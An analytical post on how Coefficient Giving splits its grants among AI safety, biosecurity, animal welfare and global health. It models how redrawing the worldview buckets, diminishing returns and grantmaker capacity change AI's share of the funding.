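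Other funders replaced some of the money. Rethink Priorities reported in a thread called *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that The Navigation Fund would support its insect work through 2026, but its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The Animal Welfare Fund's *July to December 2025* grant report lists a $214,678 grant to Rethink Priorities for a programme on shrimp, other invertebrates and wild animals. The grant paid for a programme leader and a reserve for urgent projects.

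Work on digital minds also found new supporters. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures jointly announced fellowships and project grants in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*. Longview's *Request for Proposals* invited further applications until July 2026, including for work on the legal position of AI systems.

Good Ventures partly reversed its decision in October 2025. Berger's updated *An update from Good Ventures* said that the funder was again open to recommendations on digital minds, but did not mention wild animals or invertebrates. Staff were still working out where in the organisation the digital-minds work belonged. Like farm animal welfare, this work concerns nonhuman suffering, but judging the grants requires knowledge of AI. The 2018 scheme gave animals a bucket only over the near term and had no obvious place for digital minds.

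## What redrawing the boundaries would do to AI's share

Coefficient Giving's spending figures make it possible to estimate how much AI would gain or lose if the funder drew the lines between worldviews differently. The AI and biosecurity amounts below come from a post the funder published in September 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
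| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| AI's part of the two combined | 85% | 84% | About 82–87% |
| All giving | Over $640 million | Over $1 billion | Probably well over $2 billion |
| AI's share of all giving | At most 26% | At most 35% | Probably between a third and a half |

The 2024 total comes from Open Philanthropy's *Press Kit*, and the 2025 total comes from Berger's March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving. Both totals are minimums, so the shares calculated from them are maximums. In 2026, AI's share of combined AI and biosecurity grants will be about 87% if biosecurity grants stopped in September and about 82% if they continued at the same pace.

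The total for 2026 is less certain. Smith reported in September that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion. But $1 billion for AI, $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations and $150 million for biosecurity add up to $2.15 billion, before counting farm animals, science or economic growth. Berger told Smith that the organisation had already spent more than twice as much as in the previous year. If everything else receives $500 million, the total is $2.65 billion and AI's share is 38%.

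### What the AI figure covers

Coefficient Giving describes the AI money as spending on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means supporting the people and organisations in the field. When it renamed its AI programme, it explained that the programme also funds governance and policy, but it isn't clear how much of that work the figure includes. The September post includes a grant of $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs AI governance, was one of the two grantmakers who recommended it, so the figure probably includes some governance research. If the figure leaves out policy work, AI's share of all giving in 2025 could have been above 35%.

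Technical research received less than half of the AI money. Its funding grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, which leaves $122 million and $194 million for other AI work. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that nobody had clearly been in charge of information security for AI in recent years. Security grants are therefore very unlikely to make up most of the $122 million, which probably went to fieldbuilding and perhaps governance.

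The figures are also commitments, some of which cover several years. Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab, will get more than $70 million over two years. If Coefficient Giving counts such grants in full when it approves them, the 2026 figure is higher than what AI safety organisations will receive that year.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Berger explained that the public grants database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* relied on public grants, and its compiler didn't know the total of the non-public ones.

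Those other donors supplied about 15% of the money in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. Berger thought it would be a disservice to treat their money as interchangeable between causes. The boundaries between worldviews matter most for the Good Ventures money, which was roughly $800 million in 2025.

### Chappell's three buckets

Chappell proposed the most developed alternative to the usual boundaries in 2024. He liked worldview diversification but thought the three usual buckets (long-termist, near-termist including animals, and near-termist for humans only) couldn't justify what Open Philanthropy was funding. He objected to the human-only bucket because a funder who defended it had to give animals no weight and ignore the long-run effects of saving lives, and he didn't think there was much real uncertainty about either position.

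Chappell suspected that much of the support for global health came from trust in common sense. "Near-termist" is the wrong name for that trust, because a near-termist who goes by the numbers may have to prioritize helping shrimp over helping poor people. He wanted buckets that a thoughtful person could defend, with global health keeping a place among them.

| Bucket | What its grants should achieve | Main causes |
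|---|---|---|
| Pure suffering reduction | Less suffering, whoever feels it | Animal welfare |
| Reliable growth of human capacity | Healthier and more productive people, who then help others | Global health and development |
| High-impact long shots | A small chance of an enormous benefit | AI risk and other threats to humanity's future |

Two questions separate these buckets. The first is how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value. People who trust them a lot will favour the long shots. The second is how the full value of improving a human life, including what that person goes on to do for others, compares with the value of relieving suffering. People who distrust the estimates but think healthy people do a lot of good for others will favour human capacity. Only people who doubt both the estimates and these benefits to others will put relieving suffering first. Chappell considered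 these questions largely factual, and thought it more reasonable to be unsure about them than about whether animals count.

His example of the difference was anaesthesia for human fetuses. It would relieve suffering, if fetuses can suffer, but it wouldn't make anyone healthier or more productive later, so he grouped it with animal welfare even though fetuses are human. Care for the elderly and the dying would also have to meet the suffering-reduction standard, so a hospice would compete for funding with hen welfare campaigns instead of malaria nets.

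Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a funder who took this scheme seriously would end up with a very different global health portfolio. It would choose whom to help by how much they could contribute in future, so it would probably stop helping those in extreme poverty. It would spend more on education and would have to decide whether a larger population is good. If so, it should pay for programmes that raise birth rates, and if not, it should stop concentrating on infant deaths. Shah thought most supporters of global health would find some of these changes particularly bad. He said Chappell was really proposing to replace global health work with something else.

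Chappell replied that costs differ more than people's ability to contribute. If saving a life costs $5,000 in a poor country and $5 million in a rich one, the person in the rich country would have to contribute more than a thousand times as much to be the better investment. He also thought that preventing infant deaths was an extremely cheap way to increase human capacity, whereas he knew of no cheap and proven way to raise birth rates. As he recalled, GiveWell had looked for good education programmes early on and given up because it couldn't find any. He accepted that some grants would change, but this was a much smaller change than moving all the global health money to animals, which he thought the usual near-termist view implied.

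The reply on costs is convincing for malaria nets. The reply on birth rates is weaker, because Shah suspected that there might be cheap ways to raise them and that few people had looked for any. He said he hadn't followed the field closely for years.

Other readers thought the scheme left out the main reason people give to global health, which is that saving a life is good in itself. One described a person who would relieve the pain of 1,000 chickens over that of one elderly human, but would save the human's life over the chickens' lives. That person doesn't fit any of the three buckets. Another reader argued that a large funder should state its real reasons, and that Open Philanthropy clearly valued saving lives for their own sake. Chappell answered that he was trying to change the funder's beliefs, not to invent a justification for its existing grants.

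Michael St Jules raised the possibility that machines will do nearly all useful work in a hundred years, and that an extra healthy worker today might then make no difference to what humanity can produce. Chappell called this possibility important. A funder that expects it within decades would find the capacity bucket much less appealing, but the simple case for saving lives would be unaffected.

Under this scheme, AI's share depends most on which other causes count as long shots. If pandemic preparedness, which Chappell saw as an intermediate case, moves to another bucket, AI could be the only cause left in the long-shot bucket. But AI may not remain a long shot. Berger told Smith that Open Philanthropy's original case for AI was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". People who now expect transformative AI within a few years may no longer consider the probability low, and researchers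 can test some safety methods on existing systems. A boundary based on how speculative a cause is will need redrawing as the evidence changes.

### AI's share if every bucket were equal

In the table below, every bucket gets the same amount because that is the simplest way to compare boundaries. Coefficient Giving doesn't divide its money this way. AI is also assumed to get 84% of any bucket it shares with biosecurity, which was its share of their combined money in 2025.

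| Boundaries | Number of buckets | AI's share | AI and biosecurity together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks, near-term human causes, animals | 3 | 28% | 33% |
| The same, with AI and biosecurity apart | 4 | 25% | 50% |
| Animals merged with near-term human causes | 2 | 42% | 50% |
| All four cells of the 2018 grid | 4 | 42% | 50% |
| Chappell's scheme, with pandemic work moved out and AI taking all the long shots | 3 | 33% | Depends on what pandemic work gets elsewhere |
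| The four worldviews that Coefficient Giving lists now | 4 | 21% | 25% |

AI's share ranges from 21% to 42%, even though the grants and the funder's opinion of them are the same in every row. A funder with $1 billion to give would therefore give AI between $211 million and $422 million.

Giving AI its own bucket would reduce its share of the budget, because it already gets most of the bucket it shares with biosecurity. With three equal buckets, AI would gain from separation only if it had less than 75% of the shared bucket, as it would if the two causes split it evenly. In general, with *n* equal buckets, a cause gains only if it has less than *n*/(*n* + 1) of its bucket. Biosecurity's share of the budget would rise from about 5% to 25%. On a budget of $1 billion, it would get $250 million, nearly four times what it received in 2025.

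AI's share would grow most from changes that have nothing to do with AI. If the funder became confident that it could compare hens with people and merged those two buckets, AI's share would rise from 28% to 42%. Funding all four cells of the 2018 grid would have the same effect, because the two long-termist views would together get half the money, even though the moral disagreement between them would not change any of their grants.

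AI's share under Chappell's scheme is sensitive to small decisions about what counts as speculative, and the three options below are all reasonable readings of the same philosophy. If work on engineered pandemics stays among the long shots and keeps 16% of that bucket, AI's share stays at 28%. If pandemic preparedness moves to a fourth bucket for moderately speculative causes, AI's share falls to 25%. If AI also gets half of that fourth bucket, perhaps for computer security at AI companies, its share rises to 37.5%.

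No row matches actual giving in 2025, when AI received up to 35% of the total, and AI and biosecurity together up to 42%. Chappell's row is the closest for AI, but only by coincidence, because Coefficient Giving hasn't adopted his buckets. If the funder instead divided its money by credence, merging the animal and human buckets or splitting the long-termist one in two wouldn't change AI's share.

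The assumption that AI's share would stay at 84% has some support. AI and biosecurity together received $198 million in 2024 and $416 million in 2025, and AI's share hardly changed. That may only mean that both teams were growing at a similar rate, and it is weak evidence of how a budget several times larger would be split.

### One pool for AI and biosecurity

A funder that can compare AI with biosecurity can put the money for both in a single pool instead of giving each an equal bucket. A simple model shows how much the funder would lose by splitting that pool evenly.

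Suppose spending *x* dollars on a cause does *a* · *x*^(1−*η*) units of good. Here *a* measures how good the opportunities are, and *η* (eta), which is between 0 and 1, measures how fast returns diminish. Doubling the money doubles the good if *η* is 0, but adds almost nothing if *η* is close to 1.

The next dollar then does *a* · (1−*η*) · *x*^(−*η*) units of good. The best division makes this equal for both causes, so spending on each is proportional to *a*^(1/*η*). A cause with better opportunities gets more money, and its advantage is larger when returns diminish slowly.

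Karnofsky guessed in 2016 that ten times the money would do about twice the good. In the model, this means 10^(1−*η*) = 2, so *η* is about 0.70. AI received 5.4 times as much as biosecurity in 2025. If that division was the best one, AI's opportunities were about 3.3 times (5.4^0.70) as good as biosecurity's at equal spending.

If the combined budget is 1 and *a* is 3.25 for AI and 1 for biosecurity, the actual division of 84% to AI and 16% to biosecurity does about 3.66 units of good. An even split does (3.25 + 1) × 0.5^0.30, or about 3.45 units, which is 6% less.

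An even split would take about $143 million of AI's $351 million and more than triple biosecurity's budget. The next dollar would then do 3.25 times as much good in AI as in biosecurity. But the overall loss is small for such a large change, because the money would move from AI's least valuable grants to biosecurity's best unfunded ones.

The loss from an even split looks larger in dollars, because returns diminish so quickly that the funder would need a budget 22% larger to do as much good as with the best split. On the 2025 total of $416 million, that is an extra $90 million. Giving everything to AI would lose more than an even split, about 11%, because biosecurity's best grants would go unfunded.

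The result depends on *η*, and there are two ways to vary *η*. One is to assume the 2025 division is the best one and infer from it how good AI's opportunities are at each value of *η*. The other is to assume AI's opportunities are 3.25 times as good as biosecurity's at every value of *η* and recalculate the best division each time.

| *η* | Good done by ten times the money | AI's advantage if the 2025 division was best | Loss from an even split in that case | Best part for AI if its advantage is 3.25 | Loss from an even split in that case |
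|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times as much | 1.7 | 6% | 98% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 2.3 | 7% | 91% | 12% |
| 0.7 | Twice as much | 3.3 | 6% | 84% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1.3 times as much | 4.6 | 2% | 79% | 2% |

If the funder got the division right in 2025, an even split never loses much more than 7% of the possible good, however fast returns diminish. The loss is large only if AI's opportunities are much better and returns diminish slowly. In that case, with *η* at 0.3, the funder should give AI nearly everything, and an even split would lose a fifth of the possible good.

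The figure of 3.3 restates the funder's spending in the model's terms, so it is right only if the spending was, and it isn't independent evidence that AI work is better. The 2024 figures also give a ratio of about 3.3, but Berger later thought Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical AI safety that year. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier grants, and said staff hadn't adjusted quickly enough as AI progress made research more productive. If he was right, AI's real advantage in 2024 was larger than the model implies, unless biosecurity was underfunded to the same degree.

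Karnofsky's guess may also be out of date, since AI safety now receives many times the sums he had in mind. The model uses one value of *η* for both causes. If returns fall less in biosecurity as spending rises, as Cotra thought, its share of the pool should grow with the budget.

### A sixfold rise within the same boundaries

Coefficient Giving's annual commitments to AI rose about sixfold in two years, from $168 million to an expected $1 billion or more. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. This rise didn't come from redrawing the lines between AI, biosecurity, animals and global health. Coefficient Giving renamed its AI programme in October 2025, but said it wasn't leaving any area or changing how it chose grants. Even the most favourable change in the table of equal buckets, which raises AI's share from 21% to 42%, would only have doubled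 AI's money.

Most of the rise in AI funding came from growth in total giving. If Coefficient Giving gives away $2.65 billion in 2026, its total giving will have grown about fourfold since 2024, while AI's share will have grown by a factor of only about 1.4. Multiplying the two gives the sixfold rise.

AI's share could fall even while its budget grows. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations by $825 million. Without that increase, the total in this example would be about $1.8 billion and AI's share would be 55% instead of 38%. AI safety organisations would receive the same amount either way, so a falling share hurts them only if the money would otherwise have gone to them.

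One of Coefficient Giving's reasons for spending more on AI is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than before, possibly within a few years. Oehlsen wrote that she had also come to expect it sooner because of rapid progress in AI systems, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies and her daily use of AI. She was uncertain about these forecasts and thought most of the work was worth doing even if transformative AI took longer.

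Shorter timelines don't necessarily increase AI's share, because they are also a reason to spend sooner on global health. In its July announcement, Coefficient Giving said that AI could make the world much richer if people manage it safely, which might reduce the need for global health funding later. It therefore wanted to spend "a fixed pot of GHW [global health and wellbeing] funding" more quickly. The phrase suggests that global health has its own long-term budget, at least for planning purposes, and that a forecast about AI can change how fast it is spent.

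Another reason is that staff are finding more good projects. In early 2025 they concluded that more capable AI systems had made experimental safety research easier, and that the field was now short of money and people rather than promising ideas. They invited proposals, and giving to technical AI safety more than tripled that year, across more than 200 grants. Grants also became larger. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It is about as large as the year's biosecurity grants up to September combined.

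Coefficient Giving also expects many new donors. Smith cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If their owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would donate almost $40 billion annually. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving wants them to grow before the money arrives. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it gives the same reason for expanding its work on poverty and disease, but admits that the future money could be very low or even zero.

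The existing donors are richer too. Coefficient Giving reported in December 2025 that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly half since the end of 2023. If Good Ventures had spent the same fraction of its assets on AI every year, that growth alone would have raised AI's budget by about half.

Some of this wealth depends on the AI industry. Anthropic has since gone public, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that existing funders, including Moskovitz, were heavily exposed to such a fall. One commenter reported an AI system's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another thought the fall might not matter much, since money for AI safety would be less urgent if the industry had collapsed. Global health would still need money,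 so Coefficient Giving could then have good reason to lower AI's share without moving any boundary.

In the single-pool model, lowering the standard for grants can produce growth on this scale. With *η* at 0.70, AI spending grows sixfold if opportunities become about 3.5 times as good or if the standard is divided by about 3.5. A mixture of the two is more likely. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving halved its standard for global health grants. It hasn't published a figure for AI, but if it halved that standard too, the change would multiply AI spending by 2.7. AI's opportunities would then need to be only about 1.7 times as good as in 2024 to explain the rest of the growth.

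A lower standard increases spending proportionally more on causes whose returns diminish slowly. Halving it multiplies spending by 2.7 if *η* is 0.70, but by four if *η* is 0.5. Coefficient Giving thinks returns on GiveWell's recommendations diminish more slowly than those on its other global health grants, partly because health programmes are easier to expand than research or advocacy, so the allocation to GiveWell is especially sensitive to changes in the standard. A funder that becomes richer can therefore give AI a smaller share, even if its opinions stay the same.

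### The limit on AI spending

Coefficient Giving's forecast for its AI giving changed greatly within a few months in 2026, while the boundaries between worldviews stayed the same. The organisation says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. In March, Berger warned in the organisation's letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because starting new organisations takes more of grantmakers' time per dollar than expanding existing ones. Two months later, a staff member wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organisation expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI that year.

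The staff member expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. With one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. On a budget of $1 billion, raising AI's share from 28% to 42% would add about $141 million. At those rates, Coefficient Giving would need two to five more grantmakers to spend it. If it couldn't hire them, it would make much the same AI grants despite the larger budget.

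One commenter doubted that staff time mattered so much, and named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. The staff member gave four reasons why good organisations might still lack money. Some want to depend less on a single funder. Some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard for grants. Some have only recently become able to spend more, and others are waiting for staff to review them. Only the last two reasons are about staff time. A larger bucket could directly help the organisations that fall short of the standard if it led Coefficient Giving to lower it.

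Coefficient Giving has tried to get more out of its existing staff. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Staff approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation with him. He is setting up an institute to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Large grants and quick approvals let each grantmaker move more money. But finding a founder for an organisation that doesn't exist yet still takes a lot of a grantmaker's time, and the staff member thought AI safety needed dozens of such new projects.
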